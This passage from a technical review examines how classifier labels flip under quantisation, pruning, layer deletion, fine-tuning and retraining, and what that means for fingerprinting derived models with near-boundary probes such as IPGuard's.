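The lowest flip rate comes from an accurate image classifier. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) describes a network that sorts plant photographs into 120 classes with 98.46 per cent accuracy. Quantising it to 8 bits left 99.951 per cent of labels unchanged on 16,363 test images, so about 8 labels flipped. Converting the result into the file that runs on a device changed 6 more, all with narrow margins. For comparison, that final file and the larger network used as its teacher in training disagreed on 240 images, although their accuracies differed by only 0.05 points.

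*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) found much higher rates of label change in weaker classifiers. A small network trained on part of CIFAR-10 changed 0.83 per cent of its labels when its weights were rounded to 8 bits, 3.4 per cent at 6 bits and 11.8 per cent at 4 bits. A second network, trained on the full dataset, lost only 0.29 percentage points of accuracy at 6 bits but changed 5.3 per cent of its labels. That network was only 70 per cent accurate, far below current CIFAR-10 classifiers, which would probably change a smaller share of their labels.

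Small language models can be even less stable. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to copies of the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. The 8-bit copy answered 5.0 per cent of the questions differently from the 16-bit original, although accuracy fell only from 49.6 to 49.5 per cent.

| Model and inputs | Accuracy | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
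| Plant classifier (Ahmed and Abbas) | 98% | 0.05% | – | – |
| Laya, familiar inputs (Khan and Tiwari) | 88% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Small CIFAR-10 network (Kiselev) | about 56% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Khan and T) | 50% | 5.0% | 15.8%* | 50.6%* |
| Laya, unfamiliar inputs (Khan and Tiwari) | 37% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 21.4% |

*Compared with the 8-bit copy instead of the original.

More accurate classifiers mostly flip fewer labels, but the rows also differ in network, task and rounding method, and the method alone can change the result a lot. A 4-bit format has at most 16 levels, and the software has to set their spacing. Suppose most weights in a layer are near 0.05 but one is 1.6. If the whole layer shares one scale with seven levels on each side of zero, the levels are 1.6/7, or about 0.23, apart, and every weight near 0.05 rounds to zero. If each group of 32 weights has its own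 scale, a group whose largest weight is 0.07 has levels 0.01 apart, and its weights near 0.05 stay close to that value.

Khan and Tiwari tested how the number of weights sharing a scale affects Laya's labels at 4 bits, using 1,494 items. Using one scale per weight matrix changed 76 per cent of labels, one per output channel (a row of the matrix) changed 9.6 per cent, and one per group of 32 weights changed 5.5 per cent. If we know only that a model is quantised to 4 bits, we therefore know little about how many of its labels have survived.

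Rounding activations as well as weights can change many more labels. Rounding only the weights of Laya's encoder to 8 bits, with one scale per channel, changed 0.5 per cent of labels. A standard 8-bit CPU method that also rounds activations changed 30 per cent, and accuracy fell from 87.3 to 67.5 per cent. Leaving one type of layer at full precision reduced the share of changed labels to 2.9 per cent. Khan and Tiwari suspect that a few unusually large activations enter that layer and make the scale too coarse for the rest, but they did not inspect the activations. At least nine 8-bit versions of Laya were already public, so a real derived copy could have this fault, although they did not test those versions.

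Training a network to tolerate rounding can preserve its accuracy while still changing its labels. Kiselev fine-tuned the small CIFAR-10 network while simulating 4-bit weights and activations, using a training objective that included a term rewarding outputs close to the original's. The fine-tuned network stayed within a limit on lost accuracy but changed 16.7 per cent of the original's labels. Rounding only the weights of the finished network changed 11.8 per cent.

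### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Laya's two rows in the table use the same network and the same rounding, so only the inputs differ. The familiar inputs are 1,221 synthetic items, such as support tickets to sort, with the same questions and options as the training data. The unfamiliar inputs are 800 questions from public exams and reasoning tests, with options named A to D. Laya was not trained on anything like them and answered only 37 per cent correctly.

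Running the network in bf16 changed 0.2 per cent of labels on the familiar items and 2.2 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Rounding to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each group of 32 values, changed 4.3 per cent on the familiar items and 21.4 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Khan and Tiwari tried 35 forms of compression that changed at least one familiar label, and all 35 changed at least as large a share of the unfamiliar labels.

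The margins account for much of the difference. The median margin was 5.7 on familiar items and 0.7 on unfamiliar ones, and 4 per cent of familiar items had a margin below 1, compared with 59 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Fewer labels changed when items were new but had wider margins. The median margin was 4.9 on 273 human resources items whose options were not in Laya's training data. Running Laya in bf16 changed none of those labels, and 4-bit rounding changed 10.6 per cent.

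This matters because many probes, such as the random prompts that Nikolić and colleagues send to language models, look nothing like the training data. A flip rate measured on ordinary test inputs will probably underestimate how often the labels of such probes flip, unless the owner selects probes on which the target has a wide margin.

### Pruning and layer deletion

Setting individual weights to zero changes labels gradually. In Laya, zeroing the smallest 10 per cent of the encoder's weights changed 2.8 per cent of labels, zeroing 30 per cent changed 7.6 per cent, and zeroing 50 per cent changed 18.8 per cent. Removing whole components had a much larger effect. Cutting a tenth of the units in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, changed 18.3 per cent of labels, and removing 2 of the 16 attention heads, which combine information across tokens, changed 11.0 per cent.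 Khan and Tiwari did not retrain the network after these cuts.

When whole layers are deleted, their position matters more than their number. Deleting the first of Laya's 28 layers changed 70 per cent of labels. Deleting the last 6 changed only 0.7 per cent, deleting the last 10 changed 5 per cent, and deleting the last 14 changed 56 per cent. Every later layer depends on the early ones, whereas the last few apparently refine a mostly settled result.

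These thresholds do not transfer between networks. On all 2,294 items, familiar and unfamiliar, deleting the last 6 layers changed 3.7 per cent of Laya's labels. The same cut changed 21.4 per cent in a version built on a different, 22-layer encoder. Rounding to 4-bit weights affected the two more similarly, changing 11.0 and 13.2 per cent of labels respectively. Dutta and colleagues found a smoother pattern in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where flips rose almost linearly as they dropped more of the last layers, even while accuracy held.

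Developers often retrain a pruned network to repair it, which can move its labels closer to the original's or further away. Removing 12 of Laya's layers changed 44 per cent of its labels on familiar items, and two epochs of training on the original's outputs reduced this to 9 per cent. Removing only 8 layers changed 2.5 per cent, but the same training raised this to 5.8 per cent, and training on the correct labels raised it to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy rose from 87.6 per cent to 88.5 and 89.6 per cent respectively, so a pruned model can become more accurate while matching the original less closely. Khan and Tiwari suggest that the shortened network was already a close copy and that the training changed weights that did not need changing.

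At equal file size, rounding preserved more labels than deleting layers. With 600 MiB of storage, the best rounded version of Laya changed 1.5 per cent of labels, compared with 11.9 per cent for the best version with layers deleted.

### When total variation misleads

Felicio found a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation in compressed language models. This result mostly held in a later test on three new models, for which Felicio had registered the criteria beforehand. The ratio stayed in the usual range for 37 of 38 copies that were publicly released or ran on real low-precision software. The lowest median for a whole model was 0.91, for Mistral-Nemo on computer code.

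Khan and Tiwari confirmed the relation for rounding on familiar inputs, with a median of 0.92, but the median for layer deletion was only 0.07. Deleting the last 7 layers reduced Laya's average confidence from 92 to 35 per cent and moved 57 per cent of the probability between options, but changed only about 1 per cent of labels.

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Multiplying the cat photograph's logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 by 0.24 gives 0.96, 0.60 and 0.12. The probability of cat drops from 80 to 47 per cent, but cat still comes first. The factor is realistic, because Khan and Tiwari could largely repair the confidence of the network without its last 6 layers by dividing its logits by about 0.24.

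Felicio's language models responded differently to layer removal. Of nine kinds of modification, only layer removal departed significantly from the shared relation between KL divergence and flips, and it produced only about 6 per cent fewer flips than expected. Perhaps removing layers did not shrink those models' logits as much, but neither paper tests this.

The ratio also failed for rounding on unfamiliar inputs, but in the other direction. Khan and Tiwari predicted it would fall below 0.6, but it rose to 1.83. They think this happened because many of these inputs are near-ties between labels, so the same shift in probability is more likely to flip a label.

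The deletion result favours comparing labels over probabilities when an owner checks for derived models. A network without its last 6 layers gives very different probabilities from the target, but the same labels on 99 per cent of familiar inputs.

### How well the margin predicts a flip

Margins are a more reliable predictor of which inputs will flip than total variation is of how many will. Khan and Tiwari ranked the synthetic items by their margin in the full-precision Laya and compared the ranking with the labels that changed under 4-bit rounding in groups of 32. The AUC, here the chance that a flipped item had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one, was 0.91. It was 0.99 at 8 bits but 0.78 at 3 bits, so the ranking becomes less useful as the rounding gets coarser.

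The image classifiers show the same decline. In the small CIFAR-10 network, Kiselev looked separately at the fifth of test images with the smallest margins. At 6 bits, 16.9 per cent of these images flipped, which is 3.4 per cent of the whole test set. The overall flip rate was also 3.4 per cent, so practically every flip came from this group. The group accounted for about two thirds of the flips at 4 bits and about 40 per cent at 3 bits, as heavier rounding also flipped images with larger margins.

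Researchers disagree about how compression changes the margins themselves. According to Khan and Tiwari, Wu and colleagues found that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion in 16 language models. Laya's margins instead moved down by a roughly constant amount, with random scatter around it. For 4-bit rounding in groups of 32, the best-fitting line was

new margin = 1.01 × old margin − 0.43,

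and the scatter had a standard deviation of 1.30. At 8 bits the offset was only −0.02 and the scatter 0.14.

Shrinkage alone cannot flip a label, because a positive margin stays positive when it is halved. An offset of −0.43, however, flips every label whose margin is below about 0.43, even without scatter. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the line above gives an input with a margin of 1.5 about a 1 in 5 chance of flipping at 4 bits, and an input with a margin of 5 about a 1 in 5,000 chance. These odds are rough, since the same model predicted a flip rate of 4.2 per cent where Khan and Tiwari observed 5.4.

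The downward offset also seems to conflict with Felicio's finding that shifts toward and away from the boundary are about equally common. Both may be right, because Felicio counted shifts only where the margin was already small, while Khan and Tiwari fitted one line to all items, most of which had wide margins. Items with wide margins could lose margin on average even if items with small margins do not.

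Layer deletion fits neither account neatly. Deleting the last 4 layers lowered Laya's margins by about 1.3 without scaling them down, while deleting the last 8 scaled them down to about a ninth of their size. The straight-line model predicted that 7.6 per cent of items would flip with 4 layers deleted and 11.6 per cent with 8, but only 0.4 and 2.4 per cent did. The original margin still separated the flipped items from the rest well, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.91.

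A classifier's margin can also change while its label stays the same. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, 9,000 yes-or-no questions. A 4-bit copy changed only 265 answers. But on most of the questions they analysed, the margin between the scores for "yes" and "no" had moved toward the margin the model gives when an uninformative average replaces the picture. A second modification would then start from different margins than the first.

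Probes that the target gets wrong help to rule out accurate independent models, but small margins can make their labels less stable. On average across several forms of compression, 1.7 per cent of Laya's labels changed on items it had classified correctly and 11.5 per cent on items it had got wrong. An owner therefore needs to check the margins of such probes before relying on them.

How often labels change on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how often they change on probes placed close to the boundary. Kiselev trained a small network to read handwritten digits and rounded its weights to 8 bits, which changed no test labels. Kiselev then laid a grid over a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images and marked the cells that each network's boundary crossed. Of the cells crossed by either boundary, 43 per cent were crossed by only one. At 4 bits this rose to 97 per cent,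 although only 0.2 per cent of test labels had changed. A fingerprint that uses the boundary therefore has to be tested on its own probes, which is why Cao and colleagues tested pruned copies directly on theirs.

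## Measurements: fine-tuning against retraining from scratch

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds usually reach almost the same accuracy, yet they disagree on 2 to 27 per cent of ordinary test inputs. Fine-tuning should change fewer labels, but there is less evidence for this because researchers have measured label changes after retraining far more often than after fine-tuning.

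### New seed, same data

The random seed determines a network's starting weights, the order in which it sees the training examples and any random cropping or flipping of images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several image collections, varying all three, and compared their labels on test images. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) ran a similar experiment with five smaller networks per task and no cropping or flipping. The table's CIFAR, ImageNet and iNaturalist figures come from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and the rest come from Bahri and Jiang.

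| Test inputs | Accuracy | Churn | Churn where one network was right | Churn where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Phishing detection | 96.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 54% |
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | 89.7% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 35% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 86.6% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 45% |
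| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54% |

Accuracy is only a rough guide to churn. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks were about equally accurate, but churn was almost twice as high on CIFAR-100. The number of classes also matters. Two networks that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but with ten classes they can make different mistakes.

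The last column matters most to an owner who wants to use the target's mistakes as probes. Retrained networks changed far more of the target's wrong labels than of its right ones, so shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers. But they are not conclusive, because on ImageNet a separately trained network gave the same wrong label on about 55 per cent of the other network's mistakes, even with a thousand possible classes.

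Near-ties don't explain all of this. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the networks' full probabilities, on a scale from 0 for identical networks to 1 for two networks that are certain of different classes. The average on ImageNet was 0.35, so the networks often differed substantially in confidence even where they chose the same label.

Churn also depends on the training recipe. Removing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised churn on CIFAR-10 from 5.7 to 8.4 per cent. Bahri and Jiang reduced churn on the house numbers from 14.6 to 9.6 per cent by training on blended images with correspondingly blended labels. An owner who measures churn with only one recipe may therefore misjudge how closely a competitor's independent model will match the target.

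### Starting weights, data order and hardware

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with some of the random factors held fixed. Churn was 8.0 per cent when all the factors varied, 7.9 per cent when only the data order was fixed, and 5.7 per cent when only the starting weights were fixed. With both fixed, networks trained on an ordinary processor (CPU) were identical.

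On a graphics processor, the hardware introduces small rounding differences that grow during training. The weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7 per cent of test images. Someone who reruns the owner's code with the same data and seed could therefore get a model that differs from the target on several per cent of inputs. That is more than 8-bit rounding changed in most of the classifiers in the previous section.

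In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 copies of a small network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and compared each copy with the average of the others. They found copies with similar accuracy and churn but noticeably different distributions of margins. Quantising a copy with more small margins would presumably change more of its labels.

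### Resampled and updated data

A competitor will rarely train on exactly the owner's data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the effect of changing the training sample on nine two-class chemistry tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. They drew ten bootstrap samples from each training set, picking molecules at random with replacement until each sample was as large as the original set. They then trained a small network on each sample and compared all 45 pairs of networks for each task.

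Two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, but disagreed on the labels of 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of test molecules. On BACE, a collection of molecules tested for biological activity, they differed in accuracy by 1.8 points and disagreed on 16.1 per cent of labels.

Most of this churn seems to come from the data rather than the starting weights. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the outputs of five networks trained on the same sample, churn changed by at most 0.6 points on eight of the nine tasks. Averaging five networks trained on different samples reduced churn by 4.0 to 10.5 points on all nine.

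The training sets were small, with 304 to 4,658 molecules, so the rates may not apply to large image or text collections. Increasing the BACE training set from 200 to 968 molecules lowered churn only slightly, from 18.2 to 16.1 per cent, and churn rose at several points along the way. The procedure may understate churn between real competitors because any two samples share about 40 per cent of the original molecules, whereas a competitor's data might share none. It may also overstate churn because each sample contains only about 63 per cent of the available molecules, so its network learns from less data than a competitor might have.

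Churn also varied by class. In a task where 30 per cent of molecules were in the positive class, labels changed for 25.1 per cent of that class and 8.2 per cent of the other molecules. An average over the whole test set can therefore understate how often a probe from a rare class changes label.

### Finding the unstable labels in advance

The same inputs tend to be unstable under different kinds of retraining. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the inputs on which similarly accurate models disagree often included most of those whose labels flip after a data update. An owner can therefore learn something about which labels a future update might flip by retraining with a few different seeds.

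Prastalo and Jablonka tested this approach as a way to choose which predictions a person should check. They ranked molecules by how often retrained networks disagreed about them and measured what share of all label changes fell in the top 30 per cent. According to the paper's introduction, a single extra training run caught 58 to 100 per cent of changes. According to the detailed results, that range is for all ten runs, and one extra run caught 48 to 83 per cent. The lower range is safer to use because the detailed results compare the two cases directly.

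They also report that ranking by disagreement beats ranking by entropy, a measure of how evenly one network spreads its probability over the classes. The top tenth of molecules contained 25 to 60 per cent of label changes when ranked by disagreement and 21 to 47 per cent when ranked by entropy. With two classes, entropy and margin give the same ranking, so the target's own margin also predicts which labels survive retraining, but less well than a second network does.

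The size of that advantage is uncertain because it is not reported whether the disagreement ranking used one extra run or all ten. If it used all ten, it was computed from the same label changes it was supposed to predict, which would unfairly favor it over entropy.

### Label changes after fine-tuning

These churn studies do not include comparable measurements for fine-tuning. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) studied how retraining changes labels near the boundary but left out fine-tuning, because its effects depend on the data and on how the developer uses the model. The closest figures, given in the previous section, are for networks that Khan and Tiwari or Kiselev compressed and trained further, so they include the effect of the compression.

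The last layer shows why the learning rate, the duration and the data all matter. Suppose a developer trains only that layer, using plain gradient descent. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate multiplied by the gradient, which measures how the training error responds to each weight. For one example, the length of the gradient is

‖features‖ × ‖predicted probabilities − correct answer‖.

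With two classes and a feature vector of length 10, the gradient has a length of about 0.14 if the network already gives the correct class a probability of 99 per cent, and about 8.5 if it gives it only 40 per cent. The poorly predicted example therefore has 60 times as much effect on the weights.

In the theory section, a label with a margin of 1.5 and a feature vector of this length could not change until the last layer moved by about 0.106. At a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred steps with gradients of 0.14 move the layer by at most 0.014, so the label cannot change. Multiplying either the learning rate or the number of steps by ten raises that limit to 0.14, and the label could then change. With gradients of 8.5, thirteen steps at the original rate could be enough to change it. These are worst cases. The layer moves less in practice because gradients from different examples partly cancel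 and shrink as the network learns.

Fine-tuning on more data from the same task should therefore change few labels at a low learning rate, because the network already predicts most of the examples well. Data from a different source, such as photographs from another type of camera, will produce larger errors and larger changes to the network. A new task with different classes usually needs a new last layer, which removes the old labels. An owner can then no longer count matching labels directly, even if the rest of the network has barely changed.

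Unusual labels may be less likely than ordinary ones to survive fine-tuning. Even at a low learning rate, fine-tuning erased most of the labels that Bansal and colleagues had planted, so an owner cannot assume that planted labels survive whenever ordinary ones do.

### Why fine-tuned copies stay close

Distance between weights cannot be the whole explanation, because weights can move a long way without changing any label. If two consecutive layers are joined by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying the first layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* to theories that define a small model change by how far the weights move.

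Training reduces the loss, a measure of a network's error. Researchers use the word "basin" for a region of weight space where the loss stays low. To check whether two networks share a basin, they mix the networks' weights in different proportions, such as 75 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other, and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low for every mixture, the networks share a basin by this test. If it rises sharply for the mixtures in the middle, a barrier separates them.

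*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* found no such barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. It did find barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both runs started from the same ones. That fits the churn measurements, where sharing the starting weights reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated when a network settles into a basin. They partly trained a network, made two copies and finished training each with the data in a different random order. For standard image networks, copies made after an early point in training ended up with no barrier between them. Fine-tuning normally starts long after that point.

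*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) links basins to labels by comparing the predictions of snapshots from one training run with those of networks trained from separate random starts. The snapshots made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while the predictions of the separate networks differed much more. A copy fine-tuned gently on the same task is much like a later snapshot of the same run.

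A high learning rate can break this pattern, since a large enough step can carry the weights over a barrier. The network would then lose part of what it had learned and settle in a different basin, with labels more like those of a separately trained model. The threshold learning rate depends on the network, the data and the training method. A developer who exceeds it also loses part of the benefit of copying, because the network has to relearn what it lost.

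Two networks in the same loss basin can still disagree on many individual labels, because these can change while the average loss stays low, just as they can while accuracy stays stable. A loss barrier can also separate networks that behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves every output the same, but averaging the swapped and original weights can produce a much worse network.

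The shared-basin explanation also implies a source of false alarms. Many developers fine-tune the same public pretrained network for similar tasks. Two such classifiers will probably agree more than the churn figures for random starting weights suggest, even if neither developer used the other's model. An owner whose target has a public ancestor should therefore include other descendants of that ancestor among the independent models used for comparison.

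### How far decision regions recur

Test inputs cover only a small part of the space that a network divides into classes. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared networks' labels in the space between images. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them, so that most points on it were blends of the three. For each pair of networks, they counted how often the two labels matched at 2,500 points on each of 500 such planes.

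Two ResNet-18 networks trained with different seeds agreed on 83.7 per cent of the points on the planes. Agreement was 75.1 per cent for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and 66.5 per cent for MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design. The ResNet-18 networks differed more between images than on the images themselves. Each was 95.3 per cent accurate, so they could disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of test images, but they disagreed on 16.3 per cent of the points.

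The training method had a moderate effect on agreement. Switching to the optimiser Adam lowered agreement between ResNet-18 networks to 79.8 per cent, while a method that favours flat regions of the loss raised it to 87.2 per cent. The type of network had a larger effect. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, had similar decision regions even when the details of their designs differed, whereas those of transformers and fully connected networks were noticeably different. A separately trained convolutional network will therefore be harder to distinguish from a convolutional target than a transformer will be.

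Reproducibility also depends on width, the number of filters per layer. The widest network tested had the most reproducible regions. Agreement was lowest at an intermediate width, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit its training data. When Somepalli and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels, the regions of these intermediate-width networks broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run.

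Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, offer a theoretical reason why larger networks might agree more. For two models that predict a number, the mean squared difference between their predictions is

2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average),

where each error is a mean squared error. So two models can differ only to the extent that averaging them would improve on them. The average of two networks of size n is itself a network of size 2n. If both networks are about as good as any network of size n can be, their mean squared difference is at most four times the improvement available from doubling the size. For example, if doubling would lower the error from 0.060 to 0.055, the difference is at most 0.02.

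The theorem assumes training that finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. It also limits differences in scores, not labels. Two models that score an input 0.49 and 0.51 have a squared difference of only 0.0004 but fall on opposite sides of a threshold at 0.5.

Distillation trains a new network, but it makes the student's decision regions more like the teacher's. Somepalli and colleagues found that, for almost every combination of teacher and student, the student matched its teacher better than the same network did after ordinary training from the same starting weights. The copying is far from complete, however. Bahri and Jiang trained networks on the house numbers using only one earlier network's probabilities. Two such students still disagreed on 12.5 per cent of test images on average, compared with 14.6 per cent after ordinary training.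 When two students disagree, at least one of them differs from the teacher, so the average student must have differed from it on at least 6.2 per cent of images.

### Distance and local smoothness

The most direct tests of labels near the boundary come from research on explaining decisions. A bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that an extra $10,000 of income would have led to approval. Researchers call the altered application a counterfactual example. It resembles a probe placed near the boundary, because the method for finding it usually looks for the smallest change that alters the label. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns, the new model may reject the application even with the extra income.

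Black and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of six datasets, including credit records and medical data, they trained one network and generated counterfactuals from it. They then checked how those counterfactuals were labelled by 100 networks trained with new seeds, and by 100 trained from the original starting weights with one training example left out each time. On a dataset about epileptic seizures, distance poorly predicted whether a label survived.

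| How the counterfactual was found | Average distance from the original input | Labels lost with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search within a growing radius | 1.36 | 94% |
| The same, then moved to a smoother area | 3.60 | 16% |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 8.23 | 77% |
| Small change, with a preference for realistic inputs | 8.40 | 54% |
| The smallest-distance result, then moved to a smoother area | 9.60 | 13% |
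| Search among realistic inputs only | 13.66 | 11% |

The counterfactuals at a distance of 3.60 survived far better than those at 8.40. Across the six datasets, distance explained between 1 and 17 per cent of the variation in how often labels changed. Leaving out one training example also changed 94 per cent of the labels in the table's first row, but on the other datasets it usually changed fewer labels than a new seed did.

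These distances run from the original input to the counterfactual, not from the counterfactual to the boundary. The two match well when the boundary is a straight line, because moving further past the line always increases the distance to it. Deep networks have bent boundaries, and Black and colleagues prove that moving away from one part of the boundary can bring an input closer to another. Their experiment therefore shows that distance travelled is a poor guide, but it does not test how well the actual boundary distance would do.

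An alternative, Stable Neighbor Search, looks near an existing counterfactual for a point where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. It draws a straight line from an all-zero input to each candidate, measures the score of the desired class at ten points along the line, and favours candidates with a high total. The total is higher when the score rises early and stays high than when it jumps just before the end. This is a loose measure of how slowly the score changes near the candidate, since most of the line can lie far from it.

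An input with high confidence and a smooth model around it is also far from the boundary, because confidence that starts high and falls slowly takes a large change in the input to lose. Smoothness can therefore predict well even if boundary distance is also a useful predictor. But distance in the original network may still be insufficient, because retraining moves some parts of the boundary much further than others. Black and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with two counterfactuals equally far from the boundary, only one of which keeps its label after retraining.

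Hamman and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to local smoothness in the ordinary sense. They sample k points xᵢ around an input x and compute

(1/k) × Σ [m(xᵢ) − |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|],

where m is the probability of the desired class. The measure rewards high scores nearby and penalises variation. Suppose one input scores 0.70 and its neighbours score 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. The result is about 0.69. Another input scores 0.80, but its neighbours score 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95, so the result is only 0.50. The first input has the lower score but should be more likely to keep its label.

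Hamman and colleagues prove that a label is likely to survive retraining if a stricter version of this measure is high enough. The proof assumes that, at every input, the average score over possible retrained models equals the original model's score. This is doubtful for a probe an owner chose because the target labels it unusually, since most retrained models would probably give it the ordinary label. They also show that no guarantee can cover deliberate changes, because for any chosen input, someone can build a model that is almost identical to the original but gives that input a different label.

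An owner tracing copies wants labels that change under retraining, whereas a bank wants them to stay the same. On three of the six datasets, Stable Neighbor Search reduced the share of labels that changed when the model was retrained with new seeds to between 0 and 2 per cent. Those points would make very poor probes, because almost every independent model would match them. The fragile counterfactuals would be much more reliable for ruling out independent models, but their margins are small, so their labels might not survive fine-tuning either.

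### Inputs far from the data

Labels vary more away from the data because training constrains them little there. The loss depends on outputs at the training examples, including any cropped or blended versions. Two networks can fit those examples equally well but have different decision boundaries in the surrounding space. The higher disagreement at points between images in the ResNet-18 experiment fits this account. Hamman and colleagues also assume this difference in variability in their theory, but they do not measure it.

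In the counterfactual experiments, one method searched only among realistic inputs. On five of the six datasets, fewer of its inputs changed label when the model was retrained with new seeds than with any of the methods that only minimised the change to the input. It also moved the inputs further in most cases, so realism may not be the only cause. Hamman and colleagues cite earlier work by Dutta and others showing that keeping a counterfactual close to the data may not be enough to make it robust.

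Somepalli and colleagues found that each network gave nearly all images of random pixels the same one or two labels. DenseNet, a convolutional network, labelled them as birds, while the vision transformer labelled them as frogs or automobiles. They also proved that a network whose score changes slowly enough with its input must give almost the same score to most random-pixel images. If a target and a suspect model both label a hundred such images "bird", the owner therefore has little more evidence than a single match would provide.

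## The IPGuard experiment: labels near the boundary under six modifications

In IPGuard, which first appeared in 2019, Cao and colleagues chose a margin, searched for images that had it, and counted how many kept their labels in modified copies of the target. Most of the counterfactual searches in the previous section do not control the margin. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) calls IPGuard the first study of fingerprinting for deep networks.

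### Placing a probe at a chosen margin

IPGuard starts from an image that the target labels i and picks a different class, j. It then adjusts the pixels until the logit for j is at least k above the logit for i and no other class is above i. To do this, it minimises

ReLU(Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ − Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the logits of i and j, max Zₜ is the highest logit among the remaining classes, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

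Suppose i scores 2.0, j scores 2.5, the other classes score at most 1.0, and k is 1. The part containing k is 2.0 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5. The other part is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the total is 0.5. The label is already j, but its lead over i is half the required lead. If changing the pixels again lowers i to 1.8 and raises j to 2.9, the lead is 1.1, the total is zero and the search stops.

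The part without k adds to the total when a third class scores higher than i. If a third class scored 3.0 in the original example, the target would give the image that class's label, and the total would be 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The search would then also have to push that class's score below i's.

A finished probe therefore has label j and a margin of at least k. By the guarantee in the theory section, its label survives any modification that changes each logit by less than k/2.

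IPGuard uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and allows up to 1,000 steps per probe. Every search in the experiment finished sooner, and most needed only a few steps. The method sets no limit on how far the image may change, but the changes were small. On CIFAR-100 their average L2 norm was 1.29, equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The margin parameter comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used one to produce strongly misclassified images, while also searching for the smallest change that would work. IPGuard skips that search, which makes it much faster.

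Cao and colleagues started from either training images or random pixels, and chose j either at random or as the class that the target ranked last for the starting image. Training images with the last-ranked class gave the best results. They speculate that the boundary in that direction is more specific to the target. This seems plausible, since the last-ranked class for a photograph of a cat might be "truck", and another network might well label a slightly altered version "dog" but would rarely label it "truck".

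### Copies and controls

The experiment used one target classifier for each of three image datasets. The CIFAR-10 target was a 20-layer residual network with 91 per cent accuracy, the CIFAR-100 target was a wider residual network with 75 per cent, and the ImageNet target was a publicly available ResNet-50, also with 75 per cent. Cao and colleagues made 100 probes for each target. Using 10,000 hardly improved the results.

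They then modified each target in six ways:

- fine-tuning the last layer only
- fine-tuning all layers
- resetting the last layer and training only that layer
- resetting the last layer and training the whole network
- removing the smallest individual weights, in steps of 10 per cent, and retraining
- removing the smallest filters, in steps of one sixteenth of each affected layer, and retraining

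They kept increasing the pruning until accuracy fell by more than 3 per cent. Each pruning level produced a separate copy, so pruned networks made up 11 of the 15 derived models for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 had 14 derived models and ImageNet had 10.

For each CIFAR collection, Cao and colleagues also trained 80 independent models. Fifty had the target's architecture but different random starting weights. Ten more used LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and ten used VGG16, a larger one. The last ten were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For ImageNet, they used ten public networks with other architectures instead of training their own, citing limited computing resources.

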